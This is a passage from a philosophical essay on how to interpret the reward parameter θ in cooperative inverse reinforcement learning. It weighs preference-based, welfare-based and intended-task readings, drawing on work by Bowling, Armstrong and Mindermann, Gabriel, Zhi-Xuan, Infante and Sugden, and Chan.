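
The fifth axiom is easy to break. Suppose she wants staples on Tuesday if the robot made paperclips on Monday, and paperclips on Tuesday if it made staples. Changing Monday's batch then reverses her ranking of Tuesday's batches. The axiom doesn't allow this, because multiplying a preference by a number between 0 and 1 can weaken or remove it but can't reverse it. The usual fix is to record Monday's batch as part of Tuesday's state, but the designer then has to know in advance which parts of the past will matter, and for things like promises the list could get long. Without such fixes, there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward expresses the task, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues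 (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They also gave efficient algorithms that check whether such a reward exists and construct it if so.

Some sensible-looking goals break independence instead. Bowling and colleagues show that this can happen when a person maximises one thing subject to a limit on the average of another. Suppose she wants as many staples as possible for the office, provided that the robot makes at least 40 paperclips on average. The mixed batch of 50 paperclips and 50 staples meets this condition and 90 staples do not, so she prefers the mixed batch. Now suppose a coin flip gives her one of these options on heads and 90 paperclips on tails. If heads brings the mixed batch, the averages are 70 paperclips and 25 staples. If heads brings 90 staples, the averages are 45 paperclips and 45 staples. Both flips meet the condition and the second yields more staples,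 so her preference reverses. No θ produces this reversal, because the expected reward of a coin flip is the average of the two rewards.

These conditions apply whoever holds the preferences. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to a designer who ranks histories of her own observations and sends rewards to a separate agent, so the conditions still apply if θ is read as the designer's intention. They also consider the objection that people's behaviour often violates the axioms. They reply that people can have a goal without pursuing it well, so irrational behaviour doesn't show that the goal itself breaks any axiom. This seems right, but the robot still has to work out which behaviour reflects the person's goal and which reflects mistakes in pursuing it.

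### The small-improvement test

Completeness allows a person to be indifferent between two options, but it rules out being unable to compare them. Bowling and colleagues contrast someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana with someone who can't compare justice and mercy. Philosophers distinguish the two cases by improving one option slightly.

At θ = 0.5, a batch of 90 paperclips and a batch of 90 staples are each worth 45, so the human is indifferent between them. Adding a 91st paperclip raises the value of the paperclips to 45.5, so she must prefer them. If someone is truly indifferent between two options, even the smallest improvement to one makes them prefer it.

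No value of θ can represent the preferences of someone who cannot rank 90 paperclips against 90 staples, and still cannot when offered 91 paperclips instead, although she prefers 91 paperclips to 90. If a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1−θ, the first comparison is a tie only when 90θ = 90(1−θ), which gives θ = 0.5. The second is a tie only when 91θ = 90(1−θ), which gives θ = 90/181, or about 0.497. θ cannot have both values.

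In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe someone choosing between a democratic country where she is at severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. An extra hundred dollars a year in the second country would probably not settle her choice. They call such a case a preferential gap and cite experiments by economists that found incomplete preferences in real people.

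A defender of θ can say that the person has an exact exchange rate but doesn't know it to three decimal places, and the test alone can't refute this. But the reply becomes less convincing as the improvements needed to settle her preference get larger. Suppose her ranking corresponds to a range of weights from 0.4 to 0.6, and she prefers one batch to another only when it is better at every weight in the range. She then prefers 90 staples to any batch of fewer than 60 paperclips, and prefers the paperclips once there are more than 135. In between, she is undecided. Anyone who claims that one exact weight governs her preferences even there should have some evidence for it beyond the convenience of the model.

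A range of weights can describe the robot's uncertainty about θ or the human's ranking itself, and the two call for different behaviour. Suppose the robot must choose between 90 staples and 91 paperclips, and thinks θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. It expects a reward of 45 from the staples and 45.5 from the paperclips. If it could learn θ first, it would expect about 49.8, so it would give up as much as 4.3 in reward to ask her. If the range describes her ranking itself, there is no θ to learn, and she will make up any answer she gives on the spot.

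Some formalisms allow gaps in a person's ranking of outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest utilities that are intervals, or rewards with several components that are not added together. The robot then needs a further rule for acting when her ranking doesn't settle which option is better. In the office, for example, it has to make something even though none of the three standard batches is better than another at every weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

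### The case against preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton use preferential gaps as part of a broader attack on what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment. They count CIRL's founding paper among the work that assumes a reward function can model human preferences. Applied to θ, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. θ can stand for someone's preferences only if some reward function represents them.
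2. A reward function that returns a single number ranks every pair of outcomes.
3. People's rankings have gaps, because some of their values have no common measure, and rationality doesn't require them to fill these gaps.
4. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking of familiar options doesn't settle how they would rank new ones.
5. Preferences also depend on context and social norms, and they change.
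6. Maximising θ is therefore suitable only for tasks narrow enough that people are willing to trade all the relevant values off against each other.

Hardly anyone disputes that a single-number reward ranks all options. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the reward hypothesis therefore means giving up on goals that involve incomparable options.

The claim that gaps can be rational is more controversial. The standard argument against it is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by her own standards. Suppose the undecided woman holds 91 paperclips. A trader offers her 90 staples for them, then 90 paperclips for the staples. She has no reason to refuse either trade, but she ends up with one paperclip fewer than she started with. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses such an argument to defend completeness, and then uses completeness to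 defend the other axioms.

Elliott Thornley argues, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree, that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid being led into a loss if she never accepts something worse than an option she has already turned down. After trading 91 paperclips for 90 staples, she would refuse to trade the staples for 90 paperclips. Her choice between the staples and the 90 paperclips therefore depends on what she used to own. Gustafsson holds that rational choice should depend only on what is still ahead, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think we should give up this principle. Their position seems reasonable to the extent that people already care about past options in ordinary life, but someone who finds the principle obvious will see the dependence on history as a further sign that incomplete preferences are irrational.

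Either way, a CIRL robot will struggle to interpret her choices. If she swaps 91 paperclips for 90 staples, θ can be at most 90/181. If on another day she swaps 91 staples for 90 paperclips, θ must be at least 91/181. No value of θ fits both swaps, so the robot can only conclude that one of them was a mistake, although neither was.

The premise about reasons concerns new situations. Suppose she ranks the mixed batch highest because it keeps two departments happy, and the robot then learns to make hole punches. The robot can use her reason, but not her ranking of batches of paperclips and staples, to decide what to do about hole punches. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to handling this by adding each department's happiness to R as a feature and letting θ weigh the features. They argue that this still puts all values on one scale, and that concepts like helpfulness are too complex to treat as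 observable features. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do. They would rather model a decision in stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several standards, combines these evaluations where she can, and then decides.

However, the definition of CIRL allows R to contain such calculations. The premise about reasons is a stronger objection to learning θ from a few choices than to the idea that some θ could encode her ranking. Unlike Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Abel and Ho speculate that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference relation. The two views are compatible, since a goal can amount to a ranking that she arrived at through reasons. Abel and Ho leave open what kind of ranking it is, and they list several ways of writing goals that can express more than a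 Markov reward can, such as temporal logic, which can refer to the order of events.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the preferences people report are often judgements about one kind of goodness, such as how well an answer follows instructions. A robot may not be able to infer from these what the person wants overall. Changing preferences are a larger problem, because CIRL fixes θ at the start and a single θ may not be able to represent them.

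Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept scalar rewards for jobs like buying groceries or planning a trip, where it is usually clear how to weigh cost against quality. The office example is a job of this kind, so θ = 0.49 can describe a preference there reasonably well. Russell's whole futures are not in this category because they contain every value a person has. For an assistant that works across someone's life, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the target to be a standard for good assistants, agreed upon by the people it affects. A designer could write such a standard into a reward function and call its parameter θ, but then θ would no longer stand for the user's preferences.

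Later work has mostly taken up their diagnosis. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* builds on it and reviews 94 papers on value alignment, most of which do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. A research brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich (IEAI, 2026) also starts from that diagnosis. This supports the claim that the assumption is widespread, but does not show that it is wrong.

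### Preferences and mistakes

Even a person with a complete and coherent ranking makes mistakes, so a robot has to work out which of her choices express her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't do this from behaviour alone.

They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of her skill, bias and forgetfulness. They make the robot's task as easy as possible by letting it know exactly what she would do in every state. The robot then looks for pairs that satisfy p(R) = π, where π is her policy.

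For every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to π, because a planner can output π whatever the reward function is. The human's behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. She might care about nothing, or she might be perfectly rational and value each of her actions for its own sake. She might also be perfectly anti-rational, with the opposite values, and choose the worst action every time.

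In the office example, a person makes two staples if she has θ = 0.1 and picks her best option, or if she has θ = 0.9 and picks her worst. A robot that assumes she picked her best option will make 90 staples, while one that assumes she picked her worst will make 90 paperclips. If her θ is really 0.1, the 90 staples are worth 81 to her and the 90 paperclips are worth 9.

The ambiguities of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning either don't affect which actions are best or disappear once the robot has watched the person in enough environments. But watching her in more environments can't rule out that she is anti-rational, because that hypothesis fits the new behaviour as well. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a robot follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible regret.

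Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. All three of the odd stories are about as short as any that fit, because one can construct them directly from the policy. The anti-rational mirror image of the true story needs only two extra minus signs. The true story is probably longer than these three, since it has to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to give the size of this effect for wine and for chocolate. The claim that the true story is longer is a conjecture that they support with informal arguments, and measures of program length depend on the programming language.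 But behaviour alone can't rule out a reward function, whether or not the conjecture is true and whichever language is used.

The robot needs an assumption that it can't get from watching the human. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and note that people must share some of them, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. CIRL has one built in. Its solutions assume that the human chooses well given how the robot will respond, and the noisier versions assume that she is more likely to choose a better option than a worse one.

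Even this modest assumption affects what the robot can learn from her choice. In the noisy model, a negative value of the reliability parameter β means that she tends to choose badly. Suppose the robot thinks that β is equally likely to be 2 or −2. If she makes two staples, that choice is exactly as likely under each low θ with β = 2 as under the corresponding high θ with β = −2. The robot's mean for θ stays at 0.5, and it will make the mixed batch whatever she does. If the robot is certain that β = 2, seeing her make two staples lowers its mean to about 0.28, and it makes 90 staples.

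Asking her what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and the robot has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put more hope in resource rationality, the idea that apparent errors often come from sensible use of limited time and attention. Assuming this would narrow down the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this approach would work in practice and object that it assumes human goals roughly match those of evolution.

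### Wrong models of the human

The assumption that restores the inference, that people's errors are random noise around the best choice, can also be false. Some errors are systematic, and a robot that treats them as noise may grow more confident in the wrong θ with every observation.

Procrastination is a good example. Suppose the woman in the office has a week to do a stocktake, which takes 1 unit of effort on the day she does it and brings a benefit of 2.5 the next day. She discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Doing it today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, while doing it tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33. So she puts it off, and the next day she puts it off again for the same reason. On the last day, she can only choose between 0.25 and nothing, so she does it.

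A robot that assumes she doesn't discount hyperbolically sees her skip the stocktake day after day. If waiting has even a small downside, someone who thought the stocktake was worth the effort would have done it on Monday. By Thursday the robot is fairly sure that the benefit is less than the effort, and it might take the stocktake off her calendar to help her. A robot that allows for hyperbolic discounting can also consider that she thinks the stocktake is worth doing but keeps putting it off. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues built systems of this kind, which infer a person's biases and preferences together.

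Mistakes about what she knows have similar effects. If she makes staples because she believes the paperclip machine is broken, a robot that assumes she is fully informed will underestimate θ. Good predictions don't guarantee that the model is right, either. A clerk might file invoices for 49 days to pass an audit on the fiftieth. A model on which she loves filing predicts her correctly on 49 of the 50 days. A model that includes the audit but is slightly wrong about her daily routine could easily predict her less accurately, even though it represents her goal correctly.

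The robot can also learn too little about θ if it assumes the human acts too randomly or too close to optimally. In their navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot assumed the human's path to be. A robot that assumed random movement learned nothing from the path. When the robot assumed a perfectly optimal path, many values of θ led to the same path, so the human couldn't signal which was hers. Regret was lowest between these extremes. But an algorithm again played the human, so the best setting for real people may be different.

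Errors in the parameter space also do damage, even if the robot is right about how people choose. Hadfield-Menell told the Future of Life Institute that a robot becomes overconfident about what people want if it starts out believing they care about only a few things.

Giving the robot a more flexible model of human error makes θ harder to identify, because the more kinds of error the model allows, the more values of θ fit any given choice. A model that allows every kind of error is subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Designers therefore have to decide which of a person's choices count as mistakes before the robot observes any of them, and if they decide wrongly, they may not be able to tell from more data on the same person.

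## The parameter as a person's welfare

A designer needs a standard for deciding which of a person's choices are mistakes, and one obvious standard is what is good for that person. On the welfare reading, θ describes how much better or worse each outcome makes her life, whether or not she would choose it.

Hadfield-Menell has tentatively suggested this reading twice. In his 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he described the fixed preferences in CIRL as "effectively the humans welfare". Talking with philosophers had led him to think that θ was a little closer to welfare in their sense than to preferences, and that welfare was "maybe" the more static of the two. He then said that θ encodes what you would like the system to do, so he gave both readings without choosing between them. He was also unsure whether there are any preferences for θ to describe, and called them "ultimately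 a fiction of some kind", though a useful one.

In 2021 he told AXRP that one could let θ represent a welfare function. It might then be reasonable to treat θ as fixed, but its connection to behaviour "might be incredibly complicated", and the human might not know θ at the start of the game. If θ instead describes how she feels from day to day, the usual assumptions about her behaviour become more reasonable, but θ changes over time. Welfare is therefore appealing as an interpretation of θ because it might stay fixed, though whether it does depends on what welfare is.

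### Three theories of welfare

Welfare, or well-being, is what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is good only as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of it into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. This scheme comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes his definitions in order to argue for a more expansive one. For θ to stand for welfare, the theory has to supply a standard that is fixed, that belongs to one person, and that one can write as a reward function. (Her level of welfare can still go up and down. Only the standard that determines it has to stay the same.)

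On hedonist theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. This suits a reward function, since pleasure comes moment by moment and can be added up. But discounting conflicts with the usual hedonist view that the timing of a pleasure makes no difference. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 per day, a pleasure a year from now counts for only about 2.6% of the same pleasure today. A designer can avoid this by setting γ to 1 in a game with a definite end.

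Whether a hedonist θ is fixed depends on whether the world state includes the human's feelings. If it doesn't, θ has to record how much pleasure she gets from paperclips and staples, and this changes when she gets bored of staples. If the world state does include her feelings, the reward is just the amount of pleasure in that state. This standard never changes, but it is the same for everyone, so θ has nothing left to describe. The robot may still not know what pleases her, but that is now a fact about how the world works, so it belongs in the transition rule T, which CIRL takes as given.

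On desire theories, the best life for a person is the one that best fulfils her desires over its whole course. A desire counts as fulfilled if what she wants happens, even if she never hears about it. Since desires come and go, θ would have to cover the desires of her whole lifetime. Many of them also have nothing to do with her own life. Parfit imagines meeting an ill stranger, hoping he recovers, and never seeing him again. If the stranger does recover, it is hard to believe that his recovery makes one's own life go better.

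Desire theorists can exclude such cases by counting only desires about one's own life, but θ will then leave out some of a person's preferences. If the woman in the office buys staples from a more expensive supplier because it treats its workers well, her ranking reflects their treatment even if it does her no good. A desire theory also requires desires to meet the conditions on preferences from the last section, such as completeness. Desires can also adapt to bad circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation. A robot that learned θ from their desires would infer that they need very little.

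On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Gabriel mentions health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. These theories do best at keeping θ fixed, because the list doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. But the robot can learn about θ from watching the human only if the weights on the list differ between people. If they were the same for everyone, Θ would contain a single value, and the robot could learn more from research on what makes lives go well. A reward function also needs exact exchange rates between goods like friendship and health, and someone who doubts that people's preferences contain such rates will probably doubt that their welfare does.

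Autonomy seems harder to write as a reward, because it depends on who made the choice as well as the outcome. CIRL can represent this because R takes both players' actions as inputs. R can therefore be higher when the human decides to make a staple than when the robot makes one in her place.

The welfare reading helps with the problem of a common scale. On the preference reading, multiplying every reward under θ = 0.4 by ten changes nothing about her preferences. If rewards measure welfare, it means she has ten times as much at stake when her θ is 0.4. For a hedonist, this is a fact about how much pleasure or pain the outcomes would bring her, although it may be very hard to measure.

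### Correcting what people want

Many economists and philosophers have tried to work out what is good for a person by starting with what she wants and correcting for her mistakes. In "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour" (in Sen and Williams, *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. A person's manifest preferences are the ones her behaviour shows, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi uses the term "informed preferences" and includes drug addiction among his examples.

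The philosopher Peter Railton gave a more elaborate version in 1986. He asks what a fully informed and rational version of a person would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead, so clear fluids are good for him.

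Railton appeals to what a person's informed self would advise, rather than what it would want for itself, because the two can differ. Someone who knew everything would not need a map, but she would want her actual self to carry one. In a CIRL game, θ could be the reward function that the human's informed self would recommend for her. This θ would be specific to one person and would probably change less than her moods do.

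Informed preferences can differ from objective welfare. Gabriel points out that full information and good instrumental reasoning are compatible with any goal, including a harmful one. Someone could know all the facts and still devote her life to counting the blades of grass in a field, neglecting her health and relationships. That life may be good for her on an informed-desire theory, but it is bad on most objective-list theories.

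A second set of objections concerns whether the idea of a fully informed self makes sense. To compare possible lives, she would have to know what living each one is like. In 1994 David Sobel argued that no one could hold all this knowledge at once. The experience of growing up in an Amish community, for instance, may depend partly on not knowing what other lives are on offer, so someone who knows what those lives are like can't have it. If she instead lived the lives one at a time and forgot each before starting the next, she could never compare them. Sobel also worried that a fully informed self might see her actual self as we might see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead.

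Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that taking in so much information would change someone's personality. The changed person might care about quite different things, and it is unclear why her opinion should settle what is good for the person she was before. Asking her to judge from a neutral point of view wouldn't solve this, because any point of view comes with traits and concerns that affect how she responds to the facts.

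Railton's account contains part of a reply, since the informed self has to consider what she would want if she were about to take the actual person's place, with that person's tastes and limits. This makes the brain-injury case less worrying, though it doesn't explain how she compares whole lives. One can also require less information. Lonnie needs only one medical fact to choose between milk and water, and learning it won't turn him into someone else. For a robot with a narrow job, this smaller correction may be enough to define θ. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are much more serious if θ has to rank whole futures, as in Russell's proposal.

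### Whether a consistent self lies underneath

The small correction assumes that a person's choices would be consistent if she made no errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) dispute this in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticise a method that behavioural economists use to measure welfare when someone's choices are inconsistent. The economists treat the inconsistency as a mistake and try to reconstruct what she would have chosen with full attention and information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell.

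They start from experiments in which a person's choices clearly conflict but nothing shows which choice is wrong. In one, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while others who could choose between a mug and cash valued the mug at $3.12. In another, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. It seems irrational for the time of choosing to matter, but an economist can't tell from this which snack is the mistake.

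The main argument uses an example from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, in which the director of a cafeteria decides which food to display most prominently. Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever is in front. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the cake will do to his health and how much he will enjoy it. If some formula combined these facts into a single ranking, he could compute the answer, but neither economics nor the theory of rational choice gives a reason to think that one exists. If reasoning does not settle the choice, SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whatever is in front and breaks no rule of good reasoning by taking it, so his choices depend on the display as much as Joe's do, even though he makes no errors.

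If a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make up the missing part of his. That part would be an imaginary person's arbitrary invention, so it would be hard to claim that Joe already has it.

A CIRL robot that arranges the food would run into the same difficulty. If θ ranks only cake and fruit, the only value that fits both of Joe's choices makes him indifferent, but he would pay a small premium for whichever is in front. A designer could make Joe's choices consistent by adding the display to the world state, so that "cake in front" and "cake at the back" count as different options. The robot would still have to decide which display is better for Joe, and his choices don't show that. They show only that he prefers cake in front to fruit at the back, and fruit in front to cake at the back.

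Hausman replied that one can sometimes identify a person's real preference without supposing that there is a rational agent inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, that is enough to show that health matters more to him than sweets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), answered by adding details to Joe's case. Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter and that one can be too rigid about resolutions. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria to buy the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which mood reflects his true self doesn't help if his answer also depends on his mood.

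This seems a sound objection to inferring preferences from regret alone. It doesn't show that people never make identifiable mistakes, and Infante and colleagues accept that someone who overpays for electricity because the tariffs are confusing has made one. A defender can also drop the inner agent and define a person's corrected preferences as those of the most similar version of her whose attitudes are all consistent. This requires no hidden mental process, but several consistent versions may be equally similar to her. Joe, for example, could become consistent by giving up either his resolution to eat healthily or his habit of buying cake.

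Hausman treats preferences as evidence of welfare, and as good evidence only when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. He doesn't think that welfare consists in satisfying preferences, even corrected ones. His view fits CIRL well, because CIRL separates θ from the behaviour that the robot learns from. θ can then stand for Joe's welfare even if he has no hidden ranking of cake and fruit. But something other than his preferences has to make one of them better for him, so we still have to choose among the theories of welfare.

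### Six goals for alignment

Gabriel compares six things that a machine might align with. Only some of them could be θ:

| Goal | What the machine does | Could it be θ? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | No, they are evidence about θ |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | Yes, on the designer reading |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Only if choosing something is the same as preferring it |
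| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Yes, if they form one complete ranking |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for her | Yes, if one scale can measure it |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Only in part |

Gabriel cites the CIRL paper under revealed preferences, since the robot learns from what people do. That describes the robot's evidence but doesn't settle what θ is. The woman with θ = 0.49 makes one of each item to inform the robot, although two staples would have been worth slightly more to her in themselves. Someone who took this choice at face value would wrongly conclude that she prefers one of each, but a robot that understands her strategy would avoid this mistake.

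Gabriel sees much merit in well-being as a goal. A machine that promoted it would not help people harm themselves, and he thinks people disagree less about the core of well-being than about which goals are rational. But stealing can be in a person's interest. If θ contains only the person's welfare, a sufficiently capable office robot has a reason to take staples from the company next door. θ would already include the person's objection to theft if it contained their preferences in Hausman's inclusive sense.

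Values would cover such cases, and Gabriel favours moral principles that leave people free to direct the machine within limits. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) similarly looks beyond instructions, intentions and preferences because all three can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. θ can represent some moral principles, for example by penalising theft, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a finite penalty, and rights are supposed to resist such trades. The game also assumes that a single human knows θ, so it doesn't fit the values of a whole society.

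*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to apply. It proposes that values are the criteria people use to make choices, except those that are only a means to something else. It also cites work showing how to calculate preferences from such criteria. If this works, θ could list a person's criteria and R could do the calculation, so interpreting θ as values need not conflict with interpreting it as preferences.

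### A news feed she regrets

Suppose a woman opens a news feed every night, means to look at it for five minutes, and stays for an hour. Each morning she wishes she had gone to sleep. A machine has to decide which items to show her tonight.

On the designer reading, θ is whatever the feed's designer intends it to achieve. If the designer wants the user to spend as much time on the feed as possible, the machine can learn from her clicks that it is succeeding, but it can't learn anything about θ from them, because θ depends on the designer's intentions, not hers. Her regret matters only if it makes her leave. If the designer wants the feed to serve her, her clicks are evidence of either her preferences or her welfare, and therefore of θ.

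On the preference reading, θ represents how she ranks an hour of the feed against an hour of sleep, taking into account everything that matters to her. If preferences are just choices, each click shows that she ranks the feed higher. On Hausman's account, a click is weaker evidence, since she may not have been thinking about tomorrow when she made it. Her regret suggests that she ranks sleep higher, but she feels it when she is tired and has already had the hour of news. If the feed had been down, she might have gone to bed annoyed at missing it. In that case she is in the same position as Joe, and there may be no single θ behind both the clicks and the regret. Paying for an app that blocks the feed after eleven would be stronger evidence that she ranks sleep higher. That choice also depends on her mood, but she makes it while considering both the evening and the morning.

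On the welfare reading, θ describes how good or bad the hour is for her. A hedonist would add up the pleasure of reading and subtract the next day's tiredness and regret. A desire theorist would ask how the habit fits with what she wants over her lifetime, while an objective list theorist might weigh lost sleep against knowledge and contact with friends. On any of these theories, her clicks are evidence of her welfare only to the extent that she tends to click on things that are good for her. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or expressing her values. Her regret is also fallible evidence, since she may feel guilty only because she has heard that screens are bad for people.

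How much the machine learns therefore depends on its model of her clicks. Suppose an hour of the feed is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to her, and closing it is worth 0. Under the usual noisy model with β = 1, she opens the feed with probability 0.73 if it is good for her and 0.27 if it is bad. After she has opened it seven nights in a row, the machine assigns a probability of 99.9% to the feed being good for her. If she then says she regrets it, and she is three times as likely to say so when the feed is bad for her, that probability is still 99.7%.

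A second machine receives the same week of data and the same complaint, but assumes that the feed is habit-forming and that she would open it on 80% of nights whether or not it did her any good. The seven nights are therefore no evidence about whether the feed does her good, and the machine's probability that it does stays at 50%. Her regret then lowers this to 25%.

In practice, a company may not have the complaint. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that Facebook measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it, and that companies take a long time to notice such an omission and add a measure to their systems. Until they do, the machine may treat the hour she regrets and an hour she is glad of as the same outcome, in which case no value of θ can give them different rewards.

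## Whether the human can know the parameter

In CIRL the human sees θ before her first move, and θ never changes. Hadfield-Menell's remarks to AXRP about welfare and day-to-day feelings suggest that it is hard for one thing to satisfy both assumptions. The human's welfare may stay fixed, but she may not be able to observe it, and the feelings she can observe will change.

The woman with the news feed has both problems. Tonight she knows that she wants to keep reading, but by morning the desire is gone. There may be a settled answer to whether the habit is good for her over a lifetime, but she could be wrong about it for years.

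θ has to be fixed so that what the robot learns about it still applies later, and the human has to know θ because her actions are the robot's only evidence about it. If she is wrong about θ, the robot will learn her mistaken belief and act on it with growing confidence.

This point covers only two readings of θ, so it doesn't rule out something that is both fixed and known. Most work on assistance games still assumes that the human knows her objective, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) does explicitly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets her preference change between rounds, although nature chooses the whole sequence before play. She still knows her preference in each round, so this model fits day-to-day wants better than welfare.

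### Intended tasks

An intended task seems most likely to be both fixed and known. Someone who wants tomato soup knows that she wants it, and if she changes her mind halfway through, we can treat the change as the start of a new game. *AssistanceZero* models the human as knowing which structure she wants to build. This is reasonable even though the number of possible structures is vast, because she only has to know which one she wants.

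In an AXRP interview with Hadfield-Menell, Daniel Filan gave designing a good computer processor as an example of a narrow task. Hadfield-Menell replied that even this is less narrow than it looks, since the right design might depend on the environmental effects of what people use the chips for. To specify a system completely, one would have to say how it should respond to every observation it could receive. Nobody can consider that many cases, and some are too strange to imagine without having experienced something similar. Hadfield-Menell concludes that when a robot has little information about how people value the results of its actions, it should restrain itself, for example by limiting how quickly it changes the world.

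An intended task can therefore be both fixed and known as long as the robot stays within situations the human has thought through. But many everyday tasks depend on how she will react to the result. "Make me a drink I'll enjoy" is a fixed intention that she knows she has, but if she has never tried coffee or tea, she doesn't know which one to ask for. Moving her taste from θ into the transition rule wouldn't help, since CIRL assumes that both players know that rule.

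### A human who learns by tasting

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) keeps θ fixed but drops the assumption that the human knows it. Lawrence Chan, the first author, recalls in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that the project began because it seemed very odd for CIRL to assume that people know their own reward function. His example is durian, a divisive fruit that is hard to judge without trying it.

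A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. There are several options, called arms, and each pays out at random from its own distribution. θ describes these distributions, and nature draws it once at the start. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The human asks for an arm, based on the arms and rewards she has seen so far.
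2. The robot sees her request and pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and what reward it gave.

The robot never sees the rewards. The human and the robot try to minimise regret, which is the difference between the best arm's average reward and that of the arm the robot pulled, added up over all pulls.

Suppose a woman is new to both coffee and tea. She would like a cup of coffee with probability 0.8 and a cup of tea with probability 0.5, so θ is this pair of numbers. She tries each drink once. With probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, she dislikes the coffee and likes the tea. If she then always orders the drink with the better record, she will never order coffee again, because its average is zero and the average for tea can never fall to zero after one good cup. Each time she orders tea, her chance of liking the drink is 0.3 lower than it would be with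 coffee.

A robot observing her orders starts by treating the two probabilities as equally likely to be this way round or reversed. It assumes that she knows her taste and asks for the better drink 90% of the time. One order of each drink cancels out, and three more orders of tea make the odds 729 to 1 that tea suits her better. A robot that accounts for her learning and random tie-breaking would put the probability at only about 76% after the same orders. That probability would level off at about 77% however many more teas she ordered, because someone who has settled on tea keeps ordering it whether or not coffee would have suited her better. Tea is still the better guess for the next cup, but the remaining doubt gives the robot a reason to have her try coffee again.

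Chan and colleagues prove several general results about this difference. If the human knows θ and asks for the best arm more often than for any other, the robot can pull whichever arm she has requested most, and its total expected regret will stay below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. If she knew that coffee suits her and asked for it 90% of the time, the limit would be 0.3/(√0.9 − √0.1)² = 0.75, or less than one pleasing drink over her whole life. If she has to learn from rewards instead, then for any learning strategy there is some θ at which regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

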